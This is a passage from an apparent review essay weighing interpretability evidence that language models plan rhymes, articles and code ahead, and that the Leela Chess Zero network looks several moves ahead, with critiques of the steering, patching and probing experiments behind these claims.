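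Injection succeeded more often than the researchers found a natural plan. If the two sets of poems are comparable, Haiku must have followed an injected plan in some poems where the researchers would have found none of its own. One possible explanation is that the transcoder misses many plans. It is equally possible that Haiku writes toward any strong enough signal at the line break, even when it would not have put one there itself, in which case the 70% figure overstates how much it plans without intervention.

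To suppress a feature, the researchers typically set it to a negative multiple of its original activity, which pushes the model away from the concept instead of only removing it. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. In another case study of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had to set features to six times their natural activity to turn a request for an antonym into a request for a synonym, a strength they call unnatural.

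As Jacopin points out, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports neither intervention strengths nor baseline probabilities for the rhyme experiment. The missing baselines matter little for the 25 poems, since very few lines about moonlight or bookshelves would end in "rabbit" by chance. The missing strengths are more serious because a reader can't tell whether "green" took over the line at the activity a planned word normally has or only at several times that level. The position test also rests on a single poem.

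Outside researchers cannot settle these questions by repeating the experiment, because Haiku and its transcoder are private. The evidence for planning is still quite strong. The graph suggested a mechanism the team had not expected, and several different interventions changed the output as expected if the model uses that mechanism. Strong interventions often damage a model's output, but damage would not normally produce a coherent new line that leads up to a chosen word.

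### Two candidates at once

Before writing the line, Haiku represents both "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues describe this as considering multiple alternatives, and count it as one sign that the model is planning and not merely predicting its own output. Calling it search would be a stronger claim.

Haiku generates two possibilities, as a search would, and ends up with one of them. Suppressing "rabbit" leads it to use "habit" instead, as one would expect if "habit" had been its second choice. But the published graphs don't appear to show Haiku working out what a line ending in each word would look like and comparing the two. A simpler account is that the rhyme activates both words, "rabbit" gets additional support from the carrot in the first line, and Haiku uses the more active word.

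A language model scores every token in its vocabulary at the end of each pass, so it routinely has several candidates with different strengths, and few people would call that a search through possible next words. The candidates at the line break are more interesting because they concern a word further ahead and affect the words in between. But a model could activate both in parallel and follow the stronger one without comparing where they lead. In that case, Haiku's rhyming would be look-ahead with two possible endings rather than a search.

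The order of the computation also limits what kind of search is possible. Haiku cannot generate half a line and then go back to revise the plan stored at the line break if "rabbit" fits badly. Any comparison of candidates at the line break has to happen in the remaining layers of that pass. Later passes can read both candidates and might still switch between them, but by then part of the line is already written.

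The lack of visible evaluation is only weak evidence that there is none, because attribution graphs are poorly suited to finding it. A candidate the model considered and rejected could be inactive by the end, and the graph would leave it out. Cross-layer features can also hide competition that takes place over several layers. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contained "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that repeatedly reinforced each other. The cross-layer version compressed this into a much shorter path. If "rabbit" and "habit" competed across layers, the published graph might likewise show only the outcome.

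A better test would use first lines where the rhyme word with the strongest associations is hard to work into a sentence and a weaker candidate is easy. If Haiku reliably favored the easier word at the line break, before writing any of the second line, that would suggest that it considers how each plan would turn out. Lindsey and colleagues don't report such a test, though they list a related problem among their open questions. Separate features are enough to represent a handful of candidate words, but a more complex plan can't be a single feature from a fixed set, and they don't yet know how a model would combine features to represent one.

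## Repeating the rhyme experiment on open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku chose some of its rhymes at the line break, before writing the second line, but only Anthropic can examine its hidden states. Other researchers have looked for the same behavior in open models, which anyone can download, and disagree about how common it is. Maar and colleagues call such planning universal and find it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even a model with 14 billion parameters seldom plans a rhyme far ahead. Ma and Rui tested 14 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and found only one that relied on the line break. The measurements conflict much less than the conclusions, because the researchers intervened at different places and counted different things as planning.

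### Changing the rhyme from the first line

Maar and colleagues used steering because it takes little enough compute to use on many models. Training a cross-layer transcoder can take days on an expensive chip, even for a model of modest size. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ain", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To get the direction from one family to another, they subtracted the first family's average activations from the second's, as they did for answers such as "eye" and "heart". They then added 1.5 times that direction to the model's activations at a single token of a new line. They tried this at the last word of the first line and at the line break, in every layer, and kept the combination of token and layer that worked best.

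Steering changed the rhyme in all 23 models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. All but two small models, which rhyme poorly anyway, produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhyme correctly without steering. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

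Hanna and Ameisen got a similar result in the Qwen-3 family by changing features. At the end of the first line, they set the features for the original rhyme to −3 times their normal activity and added features from a couplet with a different rhyme at 7 times their normal activity. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a fair success rate, since the larger model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without any intervention.

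This is forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because a representation in the first line causes a rhyme several words later. But their attribution graphs show a process closer to looking something up. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It started the second line with little sign of a plan for the ending. About halfway through, features that track the approaching end of a line of poetry activated. They caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and bring forward the "-ayed" sound, which eventually led it to "laid".

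Steering the first line's last word would also change the rhyme in a model that fetches the rhyme sound only shortly before the end of the second line. The hidden state at "stayed" remains in the KV cache, so if researchers alter it, later attention reads the altered version. The new rhyme therefore doesn't show whether the model chose its ending before starting the line. Maar and colleagues report that steering the last word usually works best in the lower layers, where the hidden state probably still represents mostly the word itself. If so, steering may do little more than make the model process "wing" as something like "night".

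### Whether the second line leads up to its rhyme

The words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning, because a model that picks the rhyme only at the last moment would not adapt them to it. Maar and colleagues check these words with a regeneration test. In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B continued "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They delete the first line and the last word of the second, which leaves "And stood for years, enduring every", so "brick" is no longer in the input. If the model still produces a word from the "brick" rhyme family more often than chance, the remaining words must favor that family. The chance level is the average rate at which the model produces words from the other rhyme families.

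All 23 models beat chance. The researchers then repeated the test on lines the models had written while steered. Steering toward "-ain" turned the end of the example into "enduring sun and rain", and most people could guess "rain" from "enduring sun and". In general, steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs, so the steering had changed more than the final word.

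The test is easy to pass, though. It removes only one word, so a model that chooses "rain" two words before the end would do well. A shared subject can also help, since a line about a bird's wing is likely to lead to another about birds, where "sing" is a natural ending even without a rhyme. This objection applies less to steered lines because the first line stays the same. But a direction computed from lines that end in words like "night" and "light" presumably carries some of their meaning as well as their sound, and it could shift the subject of the whole second line toward that meaning.

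In a harder test, Hanna and Ameisen have the model write two second lines, one normally and one while steered toward a new rhyme. They remove the last word from both, leave the first line in place, and steer toward the new rhyme again while the model supplies the missing word. In the brick example, they would compare how often the model finds an "-ain" word after "enduring every" and after "enduring sun and". If steering had made the model write toward the new rhyme, the model should find a rhyming word more often for the line it wrote under steering.

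On average, the Qwen-3 models did no better with the steered line than with the original one. When the researchers turned the steering off and gave the models the steered line, the models still found a word with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They did so almost every time with the original line, but this comparison is unfair because the researchers had selected couplets the models had already rhymed correctly. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is no strong backward planning here, though the results for the two largest models lean slightly toward it.

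This test could miss weak backward planning. The model can still look up the rhyme while it fills the gap, which may hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Steering also failed to produce the new rhyme in more than half of the couplets, so many of the "steered" lines were probably not leading up to it. Maar and colleagues' test removes the lookup, so it can detect a small contribution. I would expect both results if the second line makes its rhyme somewhat more likely but the lookup mostly determines it.

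Some of Hanna and Ameisen's other results support this reading. A few of the Qwen-3 14B graphs contain a feature for a specific word shortly before the model writes it, such as "night" before "in the night". The researchers activated such features while models continued 100 simple stories. The models often produced the word, and larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". But few outputs contained the word, made sense and also adapted the text before it, and the results depended heavily on how strongly the researchers activated the features. These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. The researchers suggest that the models use them to plan short phrases rather than whole lines.

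Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that met their criteria for planning. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, and seemed to combine the sound of the first line with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". But the criteria require a feature for a particular later token, so they would miss a plan that specified only a sound, such as Maar and colleagues' rhyme families.

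### What the line break contributes

The line break is a better place to test for planning than the rhyme word, because any information about the rhyme at the line break must have come from the model's own processing. In Haiku, the published intervention worked only at that position.

Ma and Rui first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line from a single hidden state. They then compared the probes' accuracy at the line break with their accuracy at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the line break's advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear advantage, but the largest model in each family did. Taken alone, the probe results suggest that large models generally prepare the rhyme at the line break.

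Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied hidden states from one prompt to the other and counted how often the model switched to the other rhyme. The table shows the results of replacing the states in all layers at once.

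| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the ten smaller models exceeded 7% at the line break. The information that probes could read there had almost no effect on the rhyme, except in Gemma-3-27B.

Patching one layer at a time shows how that model differs. Replacing the last word's hidden state works well in the early layers and stops working around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, replacing the line break's hidden state starts to work, and its effect peaks at layer 33, where 63% of the continuations take the other rhyme. By then the model has apparently copied the rhyme to the line break and reads it from there. The 63% figure is a rough estimate (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

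Ma and Rui traced the copying to a few attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own attention weights. At the line break, three heads in layers 28 and 30 place at least 95% of their attention on the last word of the first line. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, but patching five together while passing on only the information from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of continuations, about 90% of the peak effect. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

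Maar and colleagues' steering results agree. They found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui did not test the latter. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues also studied how the model uses the information once it is there. They steered at the line break, recorded the output of two attention heads, and then ran the model again without steering but with the recorded outputs in place. For the brick couplet, they measured the score of "sun" minus the score of "every" at the point where the two endings diverge. It was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering, and 4.61 with only the two heads replaced. The heads therefore recovered

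(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 89%

of the steering effect. The figures for the four couplets they analyzed ranged from 59% to 93%.

The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually influence the next token only near the end of that line. This resembles the late lookup in Qwen-3, although in some of the four couplets the endings diverge several words before the rhyme. The researchers picked places near the middle of the line where steering made a large difference, so these examples don't show how early the rhyme typically has an effect.

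A model can depend on the line break without planning as Haiku did. Haiku had features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" there, whereas Gemma-3-27B may store only the sound of the rhyme and use it later. Ma and Rui measured whether the final rhyme changed, but not whether the preceding words adapted to it. In their published prompts, the second line also starts with a few fixed words, such as "and hoped that". A model that doesn't depend on the line break could also still plan from the hidden state at the last word, so the low figures for Llama and Qwen are not evidence that those models improvise.

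### A replication that changed after correction

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) first reported in April that the Haiku result had replicated in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The models received four-line poems missing only the last word. One ended with "And found a hidden passage", and the natural rhyme was a word like "out". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and injected one for "around" at each position in turn. In Gemma, injecting it at one position raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, while injecting it anywhere else left the probability flat, much as in Haiku.

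But that position was the last one before the missing word, where such an effect is compatible with improvisation. According to a corrected version from July 2026, the line break has no effect in these models. The replication now shows only that the intervention works at a single position.

In the September follow-up, Jacopin showed that even this is weak evidence of planning, because randomly chosen features also tended to have their largest effect at the final position, though a much smaller one. A fairer test was to stop the poem at the line break, inject "around" there, and have the model write the whole last line. Gemma 2 2B then began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but the word had no lasting influence on the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." The number of lines ending in "-ound" rose from 21 to 38, but most of the increase came from lines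 that ended in "around" itself. Without those, the number rose from 17 to 23, which is within chance.

Features chosen because they promote a given word may be the wrong ones for detecting a plan. So Jacopin also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that is again within chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. This is strong evidence that the line break does not control the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and it fits Ma and Rui's results for small models. It doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues, whose evidence for small models comes from steering the last word.

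Jacopin criticizes their method more directly. The steering direction is about 29 times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 1B, so multiplying both by 1.5 may not steer the two models equally strongly. In Jacopin's partial rerun, steering cut the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. This criticism is a good reason not to rank models by the size of the effect. It is a weaker objection to the claim that steering works, because Maar and colleagues compute each direction from the model's own activity, which gives it a natural scale. Jacopin also used a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through each network, whereas Maar and colleagues describe searching for the best one.

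Anthropic later repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. The description of the hidden state at the line break after "grab it" mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, and added the difference between the two to the model's hidden state at the line break alone. About half the time the rhyme changed as intended, for example to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

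So the line break influences the ending in Opus 4.6 too, at least for this couplet. The evidence for backward planning is weaker. The published example keeps "His hunger was like a" from the original line and changes only the adjective before the animal. Other outputs were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and the researchers say their edit did not produce a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer.

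### Planning an article or a line of code

Open models provide clearer evidence of planning over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether five Qwen-3 models choose the right article in sentences like the one about financial records. All five did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. The two smallest never chose "an", the middle two sometimes did, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

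The smaller models fail even though they can work out what comes later. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they could calculate that one dog remained, but they didn't use this to choose the verb and wrote "are 1 dog".

In the larger models, features for "accountant" activate other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" features to zero, models that had gotten the article right became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied those features by five, models that had gotten it wrong became much more likely to write "an", while multiplying random features did not help. The interventions hardly affected sentences that needed "a", presumably because a model can choose the more common article without planning ahead.

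The "accountant" features must raise the score of "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than directly, as two related words might. When the researchers froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained, the influence became much weaker. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have the same kinds of features, but far fewer of them are active when these models fail. Hanna and Ameisen had less success with a similar test on the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

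Maar and colleagues found article planning in all 23 of their models, including the smallest. When they steered the models on questions with answers such as "eye" or "heart", both the noun and the article shifted in the expected direction. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's result, since steering may make a small model slightly more likely to output "an" even if it never does so without steering. The steering direction may also contain the article itself, because questions answered with "an eye" differ from those answered with "a heart" in both words. Averaging over them could capture a tendency to output "an" regardless of the noun.

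Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B (the version trained further to follow requests) on 60 short programming tasks that it solves. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not clearly classify the other 36. One task was to compute the tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the "2" was already active before the model wrote the first bracket. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a recursive program instead of using the formula, and the program gave wrong answers.

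The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the right one. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves a model's choice among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. However, the sample is small, and the planning tasks may have been harder. The researchers also left out cases where the planned token already appeared in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense, so 13 out of 60 is not an estimate of how often the model plans.

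### How common rhyme planning is

The following table compares the experiments on couplets and longer rhymed poems in open models.

| Study | Models | Did the intervention change the rhyme? | Did the earlier words lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Yes, from the last word; two Gemma sizes also from the line break | Yes, more than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes, in the 8B and 14B models | Little or no sign |
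| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Yes, from the last word in most; from the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Only just before the rhyme | No |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Not from the line break | No sign of a plan to lead up to |

Maar and colleagues' word "universal" is accurate if it means that in nearly every model that can rhyme, the hidden state at the end of the first line determines the later rhyme, and the second line ends up favoring that rhyme at least slightly. I think the word is misleading if it suggests that all these models do what Haiku did, which was to choose a particular word before the line began and build the line around it. The main experiments on open models don't establish this stronger form of planning. Their results fit better with a model that keeps the sound of the rhyme available, looks it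 up as the end of the line approaches, and adapts the last few words.

Researchers could help settle whether the planning is local by changing the regeneration test to remove the last three or five words of the second line instead of one, then checking whether the remaining opening still favors the rhyme. If the advantage vanished once two or three words were removed, the planning would be local. They could apply the same test to the line that Haiku or Opus writes after an intervention at the line break, which would allow them to compare open and closed models on the same scale.

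### What the trend with size implies

Larger models generally do better on Hanna and Ameisen's tests and on Maar and colleagues'. This is partly because a model that can hardly rhyme can't show much planning of rhymes, and Maar and colleagues found that all their measures rise with rhyming ability. Lack of ability is less likely to explain the results on the article task, since small models could produce the answer and still failed to prepare for it.

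Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning comes late because it is hard to learn. The circuit that chooses "an" differs from the one that finds a rhyme, and Maar and colleagues likewise found that models use different attention heads for poems and questions. If a model has to learn each kind of planning separately, it will probably first learn easier ways to reduce its error. Ordinary training also puts little pressure on it to plan. When a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs, might create more pressure to plan. Current leading models get a lot of it, so they may plan more than their size alone would suggest, but none of these experiments tests that.

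Size is not the only factor. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B but doesn't use the line break, while the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Nobody has identified which difference in design or training explains this. In the April paper, Jacopin proposed that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters, because Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers, rhymes more reliably than Llama 3.2 1B, with 16. But the two models also differ in training data and other parts of their design. In the corrected July version, Jacopin presents the claim only as a hypothesis.

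Given the trend, far larger models probably plan short phrases more reliably and in more situations. The results for Haiku and Opus 4.6 also show that failing to find a plan in a 2-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about what a leading model does. But the trend mostly concerns how reliably a model prepares for a word that comes one or two tokens later, or at the end of a short line. It does not show that models plan steadily further ahead as they get larger, or that larger models compare several possible continuations before choosing one. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, and better article choice is not enough to conclude that larger models form long hidden strategies. That would require evidence from tasks that need several dependent steps.

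## Interventions on a chess network that plays without external search

Chess is a task of that kind, because whether a sacrifice is good depends on the moves that follow it. Hidden look-ahead is also easier to test in chess than in ordinary text, since chess engines can establish which later moves are correct. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero (Leela), one of the strongest chess engines. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through lines of play. The researchers left out the search program, so the network had to choose each move in one forward pass.

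### Training on the results of a search

The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. It has one position for each of the 64 squares of the board, as a language model has one for each token, and every square can attend to every other. Each hidden state therefore belongs to a particular square, such as h4. At the end of the pass, the network scores each move using only the final hidden states at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

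In normal play, the search program starts from the current board and follows a promising line until it reaches a board it has not evaluated. The network evaluates that board, and the program passes the result back to every earlier board on the line. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for choosing which move to follow. At each board, the program takes the move with the highest value of

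Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the boards reached through that move so far, and P is the probability the network gives the move. N is the number of times the program has tried any move from that board, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c sets the weight of the second term. The program tries moves with a high P early, but keeps returning to them only if the evaluations are good. Leela then plays the move the program tried most.

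The network learns to predict how often the search tries each move. If the search tries a sacrifice 70 times out of 100, training pushes the network to give that sacrifice a probability of 70%. Training therefore rewards the network for predicting in one pass the result of a search that took many passes. The network could do that by running a small search internally, or by learning what winning sacrifices usually look like.

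The network is strong even without the search program. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network on its own reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

### A knight sacrifice

In one of the study's puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, which opens a line to the black king, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, its internal representation of the rook move should help cause it to choose the knight move.

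They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those in which a network with only 390,000 parameters gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%. They kept puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, so that they could look for a single third move. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the set. The filter selects boards where simple heuristics fail, so the results are weak evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. In a post about the paper, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seem much rarer on randomly chosen boards.

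For activation patching, the researchers needed a second version of each board that differed in one detail, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes after which Leela rated the winning move as bad, but which hardly affected the tiny network's choice. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6. They then copied hidden states from the run on the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

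In the early layers, h6 had the largest effect because the two inputs differed only there. In the late layers, g6 had the largest effect because the network reads the score of the knight move from that square. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although no piece moves there until the third move.

The same thing happened across the whole set. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives the move. The researchers compared this with the most influential other square in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. Those maxima averaged only 0.55. What this means for the probability depends on where it starts:

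| Probability before patching | After a fall of 1.88 | After a fall of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 84% |
| 70% | 26% | 57% |
| 50% | 13% | 37% |

The comparison is demanding because it uses the best result among the other squares on each board. A square that merely tends to be important, such as one next to the king, would often have had a higher result than the square being tested.

### From the rook move back to the knight move

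If information on h4 affects the choice of knight to g6, attention must carry it from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn, and one head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than the others. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In about 30% of the puzzles, the largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

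The researchers set that weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, the effect of removing the single weight was smaller than 1.5, so the head is probably only one of several routes.

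Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of future moves. In 22 heads, squares attend mainly to squares a knight's move away, and the researchers found 27 similar heads for bishops and 29 for rooks. For example, a rook head could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack, including the king's. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would move there. They kept the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles whose winning line continues past the third move, so that there were further consequences to compute.

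In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking information from a random square had little effect. As Jenner and colleagues acknowledge, a head that tracks rook moves must have many ordinary uses. But the effect depended on both the right square and type of piece, which is hard to explain unless Leela processes the future move in some form.

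Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It gives every square y the score

(U hᵧ) · (V h₁)

where h₁ is the hidden state at the first move's target square, hᵧ is the one at y, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The highest-scoring square is its prediction. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela.

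The comparison with a random network shows that the probe does not solve the puzzles by itself, but that baseline is easy to beat. Any well-trained chess network presumably represents threats and open lines, and a probe might combine these into a good guess even if the network had never singled out the rook move. The probe is useful mainly alongside the interventions, which show that Leela uses the information stored on that square.

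In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan asked whether removing the probe's direction from the hidden states would stop Leela from preparing for the future move. Jenner said that this often hurts Leela's play, but that random changes can hurt it about as much. The researchers also had no result in which adding a direction made Leela prepare for a different future move. The rhyme experiments on Haiku included such a test, in which injecting the word "green" changed the words before it. Damaging the information on h4 impairs Leela's choice of first move, but we don't know whether replacing that information with another plan would lead to another sensible first move.

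The effects also vary by puzzle. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none. They are much stronger when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, as in the knight sacrifice. Such captures occur in 83% of the filtered puzzles but only 47% of the original ones. In the remaining puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

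### Five and seven moves ahead

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice belongs to the group "112", because its first two moves land on one square and the third on another. Head L12H12 mattered most in this group and much less in the others. It also responded more strongly when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in lines that did not.

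Cruz then extended the experiments to longer lines, counting both sides' moves, so that a seven-move line has four moves by the player and three by the opponent. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most groups. The effect was strong when the opponent used the fourth move to capture the piece the player had just moved, and close to zero when the player used the fifth move to capture the piece the opponent had just moved. For the seventh move, patching had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network.

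Cruz concludes that Leela looks ahead as far as the seventh move, but I think the evidence is strong for the third move in sacrifices, fair for the fifth move in lines with certain patterns, and weak for the seventh. There were only 2,200 seven-move puzzles, and Cruz had to divide them into many groups, some with just over 50.

Leela seems to use the same mechanism at different depths. When the sacrifice comes on the third move instead of the first, L12H12 carries information back from the fifth move's square. The head therefore appears to respond to a relation between moves, wherever in the line it occurs. This is a good generalization, but at least one group of puzzles did not behave as it predicts.

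Look-ahead in chess ought to include the opponent's reply. Neither study found that the opponent's moves have a direct effect, although Cruz could read them from the hidden states with a probe. Patching would miss such an effect, however, because the experiment looks for a fall in the probability of the knight move. If patching removed Leela's information about the pawn that can capture on g6, that probability would stay the same or perhaps rise. Jenner and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much processing.

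### Look-ahead or a pattern several moves long

A chess player objected in the comments on Jenner's post that all of this could be pattern recognition. A network might learn that knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first, the network would sometimes suggest the move in positions where it doesn't work. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

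Such a network would also have to keep information about h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can safely go there. Patching h4 would then worsen its choice of move, and a probe could identify the square. The critic argued that these methods can't distinguish the two explanations even in principle, because they show that the information is present and used but not how the network arrived at it.

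On this view, a pattern recognizer and a network that looks ahead differ in how they handle combinations absent from training. If Leela's training had never included a bishop blocking this particular mate, a pattern recognizer would still play knight to g6. A network that looks ahead could use its general knowledge of how bishops move to detect the block in the position after the rook move, and then choose something else.

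Jenner replied that these cases lie on a continuum. A network could learn the bishop exception only for one square, for every mate on the h-file, for every mate by a rook, or for any attack that a piece can block. Each step makes the rule more general, and it is unclear where pattern recognition ends and look-ahead begins. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and cited the attention heads as evidence that the network shares mechanisms across a wide range of boards.

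I think Jenner is right about the range, but the critic is right that the published experiments do not show where Leela falls within it. The piece-movement heads and the reuse of L12H12 at different depths are evidence against a large collection of separate patterns. If Leela had memorized separate rules for one kind of mate and for a combination that starts two moves later, there would be no reason for them to share an attention head. However, different heads handle checkmates and other lines, and the effects depend heavily on which moves share a square. A general procedure for trying out moves should not depend much on whether a line ends in checkmate or which moves share a square. Cruz likewise says that the results cannot settle whether the behavior is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

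A sufficiently detailed pattern would count as look-ahead if it represents the rook move and so helps cause the knight move. Leela very probably meets this standard in many puzzles. Whether it has a procedure that works on unfamiliar combinations is a separate question, and it matters more for judging what a network could plan in a new situation.

The critic proposed an experiment to test whether a network looks ahead. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but remove one tactical theme from the checkmate examples only. The network would still learn to play the right moves in that theme. If it looks ahead, it should be able to follow those moves to the end and recognize the mate. The critic expected it to fail almost completely. Jenner expected it to succeed if the theme was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one. A success would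 still need careful interpretation, because the two tasks would share most of the network, and simple patterns might carry over from one to the other.

### A test on composed problems

The same critic later tried a test that needed no new training, using chess problems that people had composed. These are often deliberately unlike positions from real games, so a network that only recognizes patterns should do poorly on them. The critic collected 193,704 problems and kept 1,895 that follow the normal rules and have exactly one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves, now counted in the usual way, where a mate in two ends on the player's second move.

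Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, and it did so more often when the mate was longer. If it had found the moves by calculating, longer mates should have been harder, as they are for people and search programs. The critic suggested that short problems tend to have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves in which to do something clever.

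That explanation is plausible, but it weakens the test. If short problems start with stranger moves, length and difficulty for a pattern recognizer change together, and the result cannot separate their effects. The studies of Leela's internals also suggest that its look-ahead fades after the third or fifth move, which corresponds to a mate in two or three. Look-ahead would then help little with a mate in five or a mate in eight, so Leela's performance on those two should not differ much. The result does suggest that how natural the first move looks affects Leela's performance more than the length of the calculation does.

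The second part of the test used the network's estimate of the probability of winning, which Leela produces along with its choice of move. A player who sees a forced mate knows that the game is won, so the estimate should jump when Leela finds the solution. It averaged about 40% on the mates that Leela solved, whatever their length, and about 30% on those it missed. When White had far fewer pieces, the estimate fell to around zero even on problems that Leela solved. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation might contribute occasionally but could not account for a substantial part of Leela's success.

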